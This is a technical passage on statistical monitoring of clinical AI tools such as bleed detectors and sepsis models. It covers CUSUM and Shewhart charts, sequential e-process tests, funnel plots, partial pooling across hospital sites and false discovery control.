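A monitoring centre repeats its test every month, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a tool's sensitivity never changes and the centre compares each month's new cases with the baseline at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 46% after a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 84% after three years.

Checking after every case makes this worse. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, tested the common practice of comparing recent results with the baseline after each new observation, again at the 5% level. This raised false alarms on 75% of the data streams in one dataset and 67% in another, although nothing had changed in them.

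A simple rule without a statistical test can still raise false alarms. Guan and colleagues describe one that raises an alarm when performance falls below the baseline by more than a set amount. At a site with 20 bleeds a month and a baseline sensitivity of 90%, a limit of five percentage points means an alarm at four missed bleeds. Even if sensitivity hasn't changed, chance produces four or more misses in 13% of months.

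The easiest correction is to test at the stricter 0.43% level each month. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% a year, but the number of positive cases needed to detect a fall from 90% to 80% rises from 69 to 127. Methods that combine evidence from successive months can do better.

### Shewhart charts and sudden falls

A control chart is a graph of results over time, with limits that show how far chance alone would normally move them. The Shewhart chart, which comes from factory quality control, tests each period's result separately. Its limits usually lie three standard deviations from the baseline.

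Suppose 20 sites together see 400 bleeds a month. At a sensitivity of 90% they should expect 40 misses, with a standard deviation of 6, so the chart raises an alarm above 58. Chance alone would cause a false alarm in fewer than one month in 500. If a bad update cut sensitivity to 80%, expected misses would double to 80, and the chart would almost certainly raise an alarm in the first month.

A slow decline can stay inside the limits for much longer. Suppose sensitivity falls by half a percentage point a month. In the sixth month it is 87%, and the sites should expect 52 misses, which is still below the limit. The chart has only about a one in three chance of raising an alarm during those six months. But over the same period the sites should expect 42 more misses than at the original sensitivity, which is almost three times the standard deviation of the six-month total.

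### CUSUM charts and slow falls

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from successive cases, so it detects small, lasting falls better than a Shewhart chart does. The centre first chooses the decline it most wants to catch. Here that is a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% of patients with bleeding. Each patient with a bleed then changes the score by the logarithm of a ratio, which compares how likely the result is at the higher and the lower miss rate:

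miss: ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = +0.693

hit: ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = −0.118

The score starts at zero and never goes below it. In this example the centre gets an alarm when the score reaches 3.

| Bleed | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hit | 0 |
| 2 | Miss | 0.693 |
| 3 | Hit | 0.575 |
| 4 | Hit | 0.457 |
| 5 | Miss | 1.150 |
| 6 | Hit | 1.032 |
| 7 | Miss | 1.725 |
| 8 | Miss | 2.418 |
| 9 | Hit | 2.300 |
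| 10 | Hit | 2.182 |
| 11 | Miss | 2.875 |
| 12 | Hit | 2.757 |
| 13 | Miss | 3.450 (alarm) |

This run of six misses in 13 bleeds is unusually bad. At a miss rate of 20%, the score rises by only 0.044 per bleed on average, and at 10% it would fall by 0.037 if it could go below zero. Keeping the score at zero or above prevents a long good record from delaying the alarm. Without this limit, the score would be about −18 after 500 bleeds at the normal miss rate. If the tool then began to miss bleeds twice as often, the score would take about 480 more bleeds to reach 3.

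The run length is the average number of cases before the chart raises an alarm. For an alarm limit h, the standard approximation is:

cases before a false alarm ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ 0.0367

cases before detection ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) ÷ 0.0444

With a limit of 3, an exact calculation gives a false alarm about every 630 positive cases and detection of the doubled miss rate after about 53. The approximation gives lower figures, about 440 and 46, because it ignores overshoot. It treats the score as stopping exactly at 3, but the last miss usually carries it further.

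Simulations of a real hospital chart show a similar gap. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) tracked babies born in poor condition at a hospital in Bristol, England. For first-time mothers, whose baseline rate was 0.6%, the simulated chart took 1,730 births to raise a false alarm and 710 to detect a 50% rise in the odds. The approximation would give about 1,280 and 570. On the hospital's 2005 records, the chart raised alarms at the 755th and 1,387th births. The rate for the whole year was 0.81%, which suggests the rise was real, although the first alarm came after only seven affected babies.

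The right limit depends on how quickly cases arrive.

| Alarm limit | Positives before a false alarm | Positives before detection | One site with 20 a month: false alarm, detection | 20 such sites pooled: false alarm, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 440 | 46 | 22 months, 2.3 months | 5 weeks, 4 days |
| 4 | 1,350 | 68 | 5.6 years, 3.4 months | 3.4 months, 5 days |
| 5 | 3,900 | 90 | 16 years, 4.5 months | 10 months, 7 days |
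| 6 | 10,800 | 113 | 45 years, 5.6 months | 27 months, 9 days |

Each step up in the limit nearly triples the average time between false alarms but delays detection by only about 22 more cases. A limit of 3 may suit a single site, but on pooled data it would prompt a needless investigation every few weeks. A centre with 400 bleeds a month can use a limit of 6. The time to a false alarm varies widely, however, and even at this limit the chart has about a one in three chance of raising one in its first year.

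The weights must also match the written rule. If the rule allows a sensitivity of 85%, a chart built around a 10% miss rate is too strict, because it would raise an alarm after little more than 100 positives even with sensitivity at 85%. Weights set for a rise in the miss rate from 15% to 20% avoid this, but with a limit of 3, detection then takes about 230 positives instead of 46.

A CUSUM chart can also track a measure other than a count of misses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual settings. The chart adds up each day's difference from the baseline, minus an allowance of half a standard deviation, and raises an alarm when the total reaches four standard deviations. If the chart tracks both rises and falls, and the daily values are independent and roughly normal,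 these settings give a false alarm about every 170 days.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

A sequential test lets the centre look at the results after every case and stop when the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary p-value can't be used this way because it is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance (*Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems*, 2026).

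Newer sequential tests use an e-process, which works like a bet against the tool. The centre starts with one unit. Every miss multiplies the amount by 2 (0.20 ÷ 0.10), and every hit multiplies it by 0.889 (0.80 ÷ 0.90). If the miss rate is really 10%, the average multiplier is 1, so the amount does not tend to grow. If the centre raises an alarm at 20 units, the total chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, no matter how often it looks, even over many years.

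The logarithms of these two multipliers are the CUSUM weights, +0.693 and −0.118, and the logarithm of 20 is 3.0. The bet differs from a CUSUM chart with a limit of 3 only in that the bet can keep shrinking, while the CUSUM score stops at zero. As a result, the CUSUM chart reacts quickly even after a long good period, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. The bet may never raise one, but it can be extremely slow to react. After a good year at the 20 sites, the bet would have shrunk so far that, if the tool's sensitivity were then 80%, it would take about ten months to reach 20 units.

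The centre can avoid most of this delay by starting a new bet every month and dividing its one unit among them. It puts half a unit on the first month's bet, a sixth on the second, a twelfth on the third and, in general, 1 ÷ (k × (k + 1)) on the bet for month k. These stakes never add up to more than one unit, so the 5% guarantee still holds. If sensitivity fell to 80% at the start of month 12, that month's bet would bring the total to 20 units after about 180 bleeds, or two weeks.

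An e-process is most useful where a single false alarm would be disruptive, for example by automatically suspending the tool. For dashboards, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a related method, the confidence sequence, which is a confidence interval that remains valid however often someone looks at it.

Statisticians have already applied an older form of sequential testing, the sequential probability ratio test, to past deaths at Bristol's children's heart surgery unit and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using the same test and CUSUM charts to monitor AI "judges", models that grade other models' outputs. The centre would count how often clinicians disagree with the judge on audited cases.

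### Separate tests for data and performance

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor clinical AI with formal tests that have known error rates, and should test for changes in the data separately from changes in performance.

| Question | What the test compares with the baseline | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Have the inputs changed? | The distribution of inputs and patient characteristics | No |
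| Has the relation between inputs and disease changed? | The joint distribution of inputs, patient characteristics and labels | Yes |
| Has performance fallen? | Sensitivity or another measure, with a margin | Yes |

The separation helps the centre decide what to do. After a scanner upgrade, the test for changed inputs may be clearly positive while performance stays the same. In that case, users need no warning. The test for a changed relation is harder to interpret, because new inputs or a new disease frequency would also alter the joint distribution. Dolin and colleagues therefore test for a change in disease frequency first, and assume that the inputs have stayed the same.

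They also propose a test of where the errors fall, which compares the joint distribution of patient characteristics and correct or incorrect outputs over time. If a tool got worse in young patients and improved equally in old ones, overall accuracy would not change, but this test could still detect the shift.

In Dolin and colleagues' framework, detecting a change in the data triggers a performance test. A centre that has labels shouldn't wait for that trigger. Dolin and colleagues warn that tests on complex data such as images can lack power, so a harmful change might go undetected. With large samples, the data tests can instead flag harmless differences, because they allow no margin for them. *AEGIS* used one such test on records from two hospitals. With at least 100 patients in each batch, its drift score perfectly separated the two hospitals' batches, but this doesn't show whether a tool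 works worse in either hospital.

The main argument for formal guarantees is that if the centre states its false alarm rate, its power and the smallest fall it can detect, a hospital or regulator can judge whether the system is adequate before a patient is harmed. Dolin and colleagues think the alternatives fall short because models that continually update themselves need frequent labels and are hard to audit, and Bayesian methods for finding change points depend on prior assumptions that are seldom reliable in medicine.

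They also classify control charts as heuristics, which seems too harsh. A CUSUM chart's run lengths follow from its assumptions, just as a hypothesis test's error rate does. If a hypothesis test is repeated every month at the 5% level, its overall false-positive rate rises above 5% unless someone corrects for the repetition.

### Assumptions that hospital data break

Most of these methods assume that cases are independent, or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Dolin and colleagues criticise some e-process methods for assuming this, because hospital data are correlated over time, within sites and through treatment. But their own tests assume that cases are independent within each period, and the same correlations would violate that assumption.

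Repeated scans of the same patient are a common cause of extra variation in the number of misses. Suppose the 400 bleeds in a month come from 200 patients who were each scanned twice, and the tool gives the same result both times. The standard deviation of the number of misses is then 8.5 instead of 6, and the Shewhart chart raises false alarms about ten times as often. The centre can largely prevent this by counting only each patient's first scan.

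The damage can be much worse in other kinds of data. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested an anytime-valid monitor on forecasts of electricity use, traffic, weather and similar series. On artificial independent data, it raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On real data, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although its guarantee allowed about seven. The alarms also triggered automatic corrections, which made one brief episode of large errors at least 12 times worse. Their data were an extreme case, since successive 96-step forecasts shared 95 steps, and different patients' scans overlap far less. They recommend running the complete monitoring system on data with no known change and counting the alarms before trusting its guarantee, and this advice still applies to hospitals.

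The methods also depend on a correct baseline. A baseline estimated from 250 bleeds can easily be wrong by two percentage points. If the true miss rate has always been 12% rather than the estimated 10%, the CUSUM chart with a limit of 3 raises a false alarm about every 210 positives instead of every 440. Pooling silent runs from many sites reduces the error in the baseline.

Finally, the simple charts assume that every patient's bleed is equally hard to find. As Alhasan and colleagues found, commercial tools miss about 5% of bleeds within the brain tissue and 16.5% of subdural bleeds, so a rise in subdural bleeds can look like a decline in the tool. A risk-adjusted CUSUM chart gives each case its own weights. If p is the expected chance of a miss for this type of patient, and R is how many times the odds of a miss must rise to count as a decline:

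miss: ln[R ÷ (1 − p + Rp)]

hit: ln[1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp)]

With R = 2, missing a bleed within the brain tissue adds 0.64 and missing a subdural bleed adds 0.54, because the first miss is less expected. The centre has to set the alarm limit by simulation. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, which applies such charts to outputs without labels, notes that no formula for the limit exists when the expected risk differs between patients.

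Risk adjustment only works if the centre can predict who is at risk. Sibanda and Sibanda's prediction model fitted so poorly that they abandoned it and kept separate charts for first-time mothers and others. The centre can reasonably adjust for age or type of bleed. But if it adjusted for the scanner model and kept updating the expected miss rates, a fault on one scanner would become part of the expected result and the chart would stop showing it.

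### Evidence from clinical data

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from simulations. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (2024), a literature review, found 39 sources. About a third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulation studies. The only guideline contained little about statistical methods.

In one of the more useful comparisons, *KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM charts to monitor risk models for 16 diseases, with three runs per disease. Each run had 40 periods, and the researchers introduced a change in period 20.

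| Alarm limit | Changes detected | Median delay | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 0 periods | 59 | 11 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 1 period | 27 | 5 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2 periods | 11 | 3 |

Doubling the limit removed four fifths of the false alarms, and the charts missed only three more changes. At the lowest limit, all 59 false alarms came from 11 of the 48 runs. An average run length for the whole group therefore describes few of the runs well, and a centre should check each tool's false alarm rate separately. The delays exclude changes that the charts missed, so they look better than they would with those changes included.

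Feng and colleagues compared a CUSUM method with Bayesian monitoring for risk models whose predictions affect treatment. The two could give similar results if the researchers chose suitable prior assumptions. But the Bayesian method took hours to run, while the CUSUM method took seconds, because the Bayesian software repeated its whole calculation for every new observation. Feng and colleagues do not yet recommend the Bayesian method for practical use.

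In *Who Drifted*, a classical chart calibrated on earlier data controlled false alarms but missed a subtle real change. An e-process detected every change that was detectable within its label budget, without needing calibration data. This is encouraging for sequential tests, but the result may not carry over to hospital data.

### Late and missing labels

A chart of a model's performance can't show a decline until the labels arrive. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes performance monitoring as impractical where labels take very long to arrive, and covers methods that track the model's inputs or outputs instead.

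Moderate delays also cause trouble if misses take longer to confirm than hits. Suppose radiologists confirm flagged bleeds the same day, but most missed bleeds are discovered only when the patient returns a month later. In the first month after a fault, the chart would receive mostly hits and its score would fall. A month later, a batch of misses could push the score over the limit, even if someone had already repaired the tool. The centre should therefore enter cases in the order of their scans, after a fixed delay long enough for nearly all the labels to arrive. It can also keep a faster, provisional chart.

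Missing labels are more dangerous than late ones because the chart doesn't show them. If the worst site stops sending data, pooled sensitivity rises. The centre should chart the share of missing labels for each site and treat a sudden change as an alarm. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* lists the rate of missing data among the quantities a control chart can track.

If experts can label only a small sample, the centre can combine their labels with AI predictions for all the cases. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) builds on a method that computes an estimate from the predictions, then uses the expert labels to correct for the predictions' average error. If the predictions are reasonably good, the resulting confidence interval is narrower than one from the expert labels alone.

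### Seasonal patterns

Some changes return every year. If icy pavements bring in more patients with subdural bleeds each winter, a chart with a constant baseline may raise an alarm every January. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends predicting the expected result from known sources of variation and charting the difference between the observed and expected results. To estimate a seasonal pattern, the centre needs at least two or three years of data from periods when the tool was working well, because with only one winter it can't tell a seasonal dip from a fault that started in December.

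Monitors of risk models need to handle changes in disease frequency separately. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) solves a similar problem in lending. Its monitor takes the number of borrowers who defaulted in a month as given, and tests only whether the scores still relate to default in the expected way. A sepsis monitor could do the same with the number of patients who develop sepsis, so that a bad influenza season would not by itself raise an alarm. But it would miss a model that had begun to underestimate everyone's odds of sepsis by the same factor, so the centre would need a second chart for the total number of cases.

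Weekly cycles also matter, because weekend patients differ from weekday ones. A window of whole weeks always contains the same mix of weekdays and weekends. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* used a 14-day window for hospital records, partly because the average stay was just under two weeks and partly to fit clinical work cycles.

### Resetting the chart

Sibanda and Sibanda's procedure after an alarm is to stop the chart, check the data, investigate, and restart the chart from zero. This is sensible when someone has found and fixed the cause. If nobody has, the centre should still restart the chart but keep a record of the alarm, because several unexplained alarms in a row are strong evidence of a real decline.

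Updates to the tool are harder to handle. Results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one, so the centre should reset the score to zero once the new version passes its acceptance test. But frequent resets can make the chart useless. At a site with 20 bleeds a month, detecting a doubled miss rate takes more than two months on average. If the manufacturer updated the tool every month and the centre reset the chart each time, the score would seldom reach 3, even if every version had the doubled miss rate.

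The best solution is probably to keep two charts. One follows the current version and starts again at each update. The other follows the tool through all its versions against the same baseline, and the centre resets this chart only after confirming that a fault has been repaired. There is little evidence on how well this works. *Validation is not enough*, one of the few long-term studies of clinical AI in use, excluded tools with frequent retraining or threshold changes to avoid mistaking deliberate changes for decline.

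## Comparing sites and separating a local fault from a product fault

A chart of pooled results can stay almost flat while a tool fails badly at one hospital. If 20 sites each have 20 bleeds a month and the tool's sensitivity is 90%, the expected number of misses is 40 a month. If sensitivity at one site falls to 70%, pooled sensitivity only falls to 89%, and expected misses rise to 44. The pooled Shewhart chart raises an alarm only above 58 misses a month. The pooled CUSUM chart is no better, because its score still tends to fall at a miss rate of 11%. A CUSUM chart for the failing site alone, with a limit of 3, would raise an alarm after about 22 bleeds, or just over a month.

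The centre therefore needs a chart for every site as well as a pooled one. A hospital whose results drop after it gets a new scanner and a new version of the tool in the same month can't tell on its own which caused the drop, but the centre can use the charts to check other hospitals with the same scanner or the same version.

Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) simulated the dilution problem in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*. They took a model's outputs for patients from four data sources, treated each source as a site and inserted artificial changes.

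| Monitoring | Batches with a change detected | Batches without a change wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All sites pooled | 55% | 7% |
| Each site against its own baseline | 86% | 14% |
| Each site against a common baseline | 90% | 35% |

In the simulation in the last row, the sites' outputs differed so much to begin with that using a common baseline made more than a third of normal batches look abnormal. The simulation was small, with baselines of only 11 and 14 patients at two of the sites, and it tracked outputs rather than accuracy. Three of its six authors work for Quibim, an imaging AI company.

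### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows how far a site's result would normally stray from the expected value by chance. Each site is a point, with its number of labelled positives on the horizontal axis and its sensitivity on the vertical one. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, describe the method for comparing death rates between hospitals. For an expected sensitivity p and n positives, the limits are:

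p ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% limits and 3.09 for 99.8% limits. With p at 90%:

| Labelled bleeds | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 50 | 82% to 98% | 77% to 100% |
| 200 | 86% to 94% | 83% to 97% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 87% to 93% |

A sensitivity of 80% is within the limits at a site with 20 bleeds, but outside both the 95% and 99.8% limits at a site with 200. The formula for the limits is only approximate for small sites. With 20 bleeds, a normal site has a 4.3% chance of falling below the lower 95% limit, rather than the intended 2.5%. In the cardiac audits that Pavlou and colleagues analysed, a result outside the 95% limits is a reason to tell the hospital, and one outside the 99.8% limits may start a review.

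The centre should draw the funnel around the tool's baseline rather than the sites' current average. A bad update that reached every site at once would shift that average too, which would hide the fault. Assess-AI's national rate has the same problem.

The limits also assume that all sites are equally good and differ only by chance. Real hospitals usually vary more than that, which statisticians call overdispersion. In data on heart surgery at 41 hospitals in England and Wales, Pavlou and colleagues estimated the variance at 4.39 times what chance would produce. Multiplying the variance in the formula by this factor makes the funnel about twice as wide. Several hospitals were outside the original limits, but only two were outside the wider ones, one with high mortality and one with low.

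Widening the funnel can hide poor performance. With the same factor, the 95% limits for a site with 200 bleeds would run from 81% to 99%, so a tool that found only 82% of bleeds there would pass. The extra variation may also come from the fault the centre is looking for, such as a scanner on which the tool works badly. It is better to look for an explanation first and widen the limits only for the variation that remains unexplained.

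A site inside the limits can still be worse than the others. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, studied 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units over 11 years. Even among yearly results inside the 95% limits, the units differed by more than chance would explain. For two patients with the same predicted risk in two randomly chosen units, the odds of death were typically 13% higher in the worse unit. Some units had high mortality year after year without ever crossing the widest limits. A yearly or monthly funnel plot treats each period separately, so the centre should also follow each site over time.

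### Drawing small sites towards the average

If a site's tool finds 14 of 20 bleeds, its measured sensitivity is 70%, but the true figure is probably higher. Among many small sites, the one with the worst result has usually also had bad luck. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each site's estimate towards the average of all sites. Jones and Spiegelhalter (2011), in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, give the standard formula:

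estimate = w × site's own result + (1 − w) × average

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the site's own result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true sensitivities between sites. The less data a site has, the larger σ is and the more its estimate moves. If the average is 90% and τ is four percentage points, a measured sensitivity of 70% leads to these estimates:

| Labelled bleeds | Weight on the site's own result | Estimated sensitivity |
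|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.26 | 85% |
| 60 | 0.52 | 80% |
| 200 | 0.78 | 74% |

On average, these estimates are closer to the truth than the raw figures, and they stop a small hospital's results from jumping around from month to month. But if the tool really has dropped to 70% at the small site, the first month's estimate is still 85%, above a floor of 80%, and it takes about three months of equally bad results to bring the estimate down to the floor.

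A failing site can also distort τ. If 19 sites have a true sensitivity of 90% and one has 70%, the standard deviation between sites is 4.4 points, and all of it comes from the failing site. A centre that estimated τ from these data would conclude that sites normally differ this much and would be slower to suspect the one that failed. Jones and Spiegelhalter recommend estimating τ with robust methods, which limit the influence of extreme sites. Pavlou and colleagues describe another option, fixing τ from historical data and publishing it before the analysis.

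The centre should check whether a site is below its floor or outside the normal range. Some analysts instead flag a site when it is very likely to be below the average. Jones and Spiegelhalter object that if some variation between sites is normal, being below average is normal too. With enough cases, a site at 89.5% would almost certainly count as below an average of 90%, but that difference wouldn't justify an investigation.

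Partial pooling is best for the figures the centre reports to sites, preferably next to the raw results. Alarms should use the raw results, because partial pooling makes extreme results less extreme and so makes a new fault harder to find.

### Why a ranking of sites misleads

Some site will come last by chance even when every site's tool is equally good. If 20 sites have identical tools with 90% sensitivity and each see 20 bleeds a month, at least one will show a sensitivity of 80% or lower in 94% of months, and 75% or lower in 59%. CRAN's *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to free software for drawing these plots, warns against using league tables to rank hospitals in this kind of comparison.

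Patients still differ between sites even when there are plenty of cases. Case-mix adjustment accounts for this by comparing each site's misses with the number expected for its patients. The pooled results of Alhasan and colleagues imply that commercial tools miss 5.2% of bleeds within the brain tissue and 16.5% of subdural bleeds. Two sites that each missed 32 of 200 bleeds would both have a sensitivity of 84%.

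| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural bleeds | 160 | 100 |
| Bleeds within the brain tissue | 40 | 100 |
| Expected misses | 28.5 | 21.7 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.12 | 1.47 |

Site A's result is well within the range expected by chance. Site B's is outside the 95% limits, even though the two sites would rank equally. ACR's *Assess-AI* adjusts more roughly, by comparing similar facilities.

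The same sepsis model can perform very differently from one hospital to another. Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared the performance of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model at nine hospitals in one network. The comparison covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the results by hospital. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.54, hardly better than chance, to 0.72. The two lowest values came from the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest came from hospitals where 4% to 5% did.

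The model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to recognise in patients who are already very sick. Ranking the hospitals would therefore have made those with the sickest patients look as if they had installed the model badly. Sepsis frequency doesn't fully explain the differences in performance, since one hospital with a rate of 6.5% scored only 0.60.

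The second version of the sepsis model performs better, but its performance still varies between health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. For each system, they found the alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Area under the ROC curve | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
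|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth ranks first by area under the curve but third by positive predictive value, while Oregon moves from third to first. If all four health systems had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, Michigan's sensitivity would have been well below 60%, and the model would have appeared to be failing there. Each had tuned the model on its own past patients, so a monitoring centre that recorded only "version 2" would have treated four somewhat different models as one.

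The researchers calculated these equal sensitivities without the patients who developed sepsis before there was a usable score, because the developer advises against using the model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. If the centre counted them as misses, as it should count failed runs, sensitivity would be about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

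Sites must also count patients and predictions in the same way. For one sepsis model and one group of patients, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an area under the curve of 0.86 when each patient counts once, using the highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when every prediction counts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that accuracy also varied substantially with the definition of sepsis, so two hospitals with different recording habits could get different results from equally good models.

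It is usually safest to compare each site with its own past performance. A site whose sensitivity has always been 85% because of its patients needs less urgent attention than one that has dropped from 95% to 88%, even though the second would rank higher. Both sites must still meet the floor.

### False alarms across many sites

Every additional chart adds false alarms. With a CUSUM limit of 3, a chart raises a false alarm about once every 440 positives. Fifty sites with 20 positives a month each produce 12,000 positives a year, so the centre should expect about 27 false alarms a year, or 19 if it uses the exact run length of 630 positives. If the tool failed at two sites that year, about nine in ten alarms would be false. Raising the limit to 5 would cut the false alarms to three a year, but would increase the average time a site needs to detect a doubled miss rate from 2.3 months to 4.5.

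The centre can also adjust for the number of sites it tests. It could divide the accepted error rate by the number of tests, as in the earlier example of 20 patient groups. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. Pavlou and colleagues warn that it may be too strict when there are many sites, and suggest controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, named after Benjamini and Hochberg, has three steps:

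1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m sites and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with q × k ÷ m, where q is the accepted false discovery rate.
3. Find the largest k that passes, and raise an alarm for that site and all those before it on the list.

With 50 sites and q at 10%, the first three cut-offs are 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006. If the smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.1, the centre gets alarms for three sites. Bonferroni at the same 10% level would flag only the first, and an uncorrected test at the 5% level would flag all five.

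This method delays detection, and the delay is longest when only one site has a fault. That site's p-value has to be below 0.002, so detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 144 positives instead of 69. At 20 positives a month, the centre would need seven months instead of three and a half. If five sites have the same fault, the cut-off for the fifth is 0.01, and about 107 positives are enough. The method also limits false alarms only within a single round of testing. If the centre repeats it every month and no site has a fault, the centre can still expect a false alarm in up to one month in ten.

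In *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates*, Begun, MacGregor and colleagues (2020) tested this approach on hip implants, where a high failure rate can come from the product or the hospital. They analysed 251,933 operations recorded in the UK's National Joint Registry from 2004 to 2012. Every quarter they calculated CUSUM scores for 236 socket components and 1,178 combinations of socket and head, controlling the false discovery rate strictly enough to expect about 40 years between false alarms. The method identified three poor socket brands and two poor combinations before the registry classified them as outliers.

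Begun and colleagues then allowed each hospital to have its own underlying risk. The same components stood out, but alarms were fewer and came later, probably because a few hospitals can account for much of a product's use, so the model attributes some of the product's failures to those hospitals. An AI monitoring centre would have the same difficulty with a scanner that only three sites own. Adjusting for site differences protects the manufacturer from blame for a hospital's problems, but patients wait longer for a warning when the product is at fault.

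One way to reduce the delay is to use a loose limit for simple checks, such as looking for missing data or a changed threshold, and a strict limit for expert case review.

### Reading the pattern

Weak signals from several sites can together be strong evidence. Rafael-Palou and colleagues score the severity of a change by the share of sites that show it at the same time. If each of 20 sites has a 5% chance of crossing a loose limit in a given month, one crossing a month is normal, but four or more would happen by chance in only 1.6% of months. When that many sites cross, the centre should check what they have in common.

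| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One site falls, while others with the same scanner and version do not | A local change, such as a new threshold, a broken data feed or different reporting habits | The site's settings, missing results and recent changes |
| All sites with one scanner type fall | A scanner software upgrade, or a threshold that doesn't suit the scanner | Other scanners at the same sites, and the date of the upgrade |
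| All sites fall after installing one version | A faulty update or a changed default threshold | Sites still on the old version, and stored scans run through both versions |
| All sites fall gradually | Changing patients or medical practice, or drifting labels | Case mix over time, and expert adjudication of old and recent samples |

If measured performance falls suddenly at every site on the same day, regardless of which software version each site runs, the cause is probably at the monitoring centre. The centre may have changed the language model that reads the reports or the program that converts the results.

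To recognise a bad version, the centre should align the sites' results by installation date rather than calendar month. This works only if sites install the update at different times. Suppose ten of the 20 sites update first and each group sees 200 bleeds in the next month. If the updated group misses 34 and the other misses 20, the difference would be hard to explain by chance. If all 20 sites update on the same night, there is no comparison group. Hospitals should therefore ask manufacturers to release updates in stages.

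The Swiss mammography study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* shows that differences between scanners can be hard to interpret. With one threshold for all machines, the AI missed a much larger share of cancers on Philips machines than on the others. The cancers on Philips machines were probably not harder to detect, because radiologists working without the AI found 94.3% of them, compared with 83.8% on Siemens machines. Giving each machine type its own threshold raised the AI's sensitivity on Philips machines from 65.7% to 77.1%, still below the 87.8% on Siemens machines and 90.5% on GE ones. The common threshold therefore explains part of the gap but apparently not all of it. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because there were only 35 cancers on Philips machines.

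Each of the six Swiss sites used only one type of machine at a time, so a difference between machines could partly reflect other differences between sites. One site changed its machine during the study. A centre should look for sites that change machines, because comparing a site before and after the change removes most of the other differences between hospitals.

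## Using changes in inputs and outputs before labels arrive

The charts described so far need labels, which can take minutes to years to arrive. Guan and colleagues therefore consider label-based checks better suited to scheduled audits than to real-time monitoring. The tool's inputs and outputs are available as soon as it processes a scan, so a monitoring centre can watch them for changes and use any it finds to decide where to look first.

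### Six early signals

| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failed and missing runs | Crashes, broken connections, scans that never reach the tool | Wrong results from runs that finish normally |
| Image metadata | A new scanner, changed settings, a different mix of patients | Changes nobody records, and whether the tool copes with the new scanner |
| Image features | Bad positioning, artefacts, unfamiliar kinds of image | Subtle changes, unless there are many scans |
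| Share of cases flagged | A sudden rise or fall in the tool's output | Misses and false alarms that increase together |
| Distribution of scores | Scores that weaken before many flags disappear | Confident mistakes, and any change in a tool that reports no score |
| Disagreement with other models | Individual results that deserve a second look | Mistakes that all the models make |

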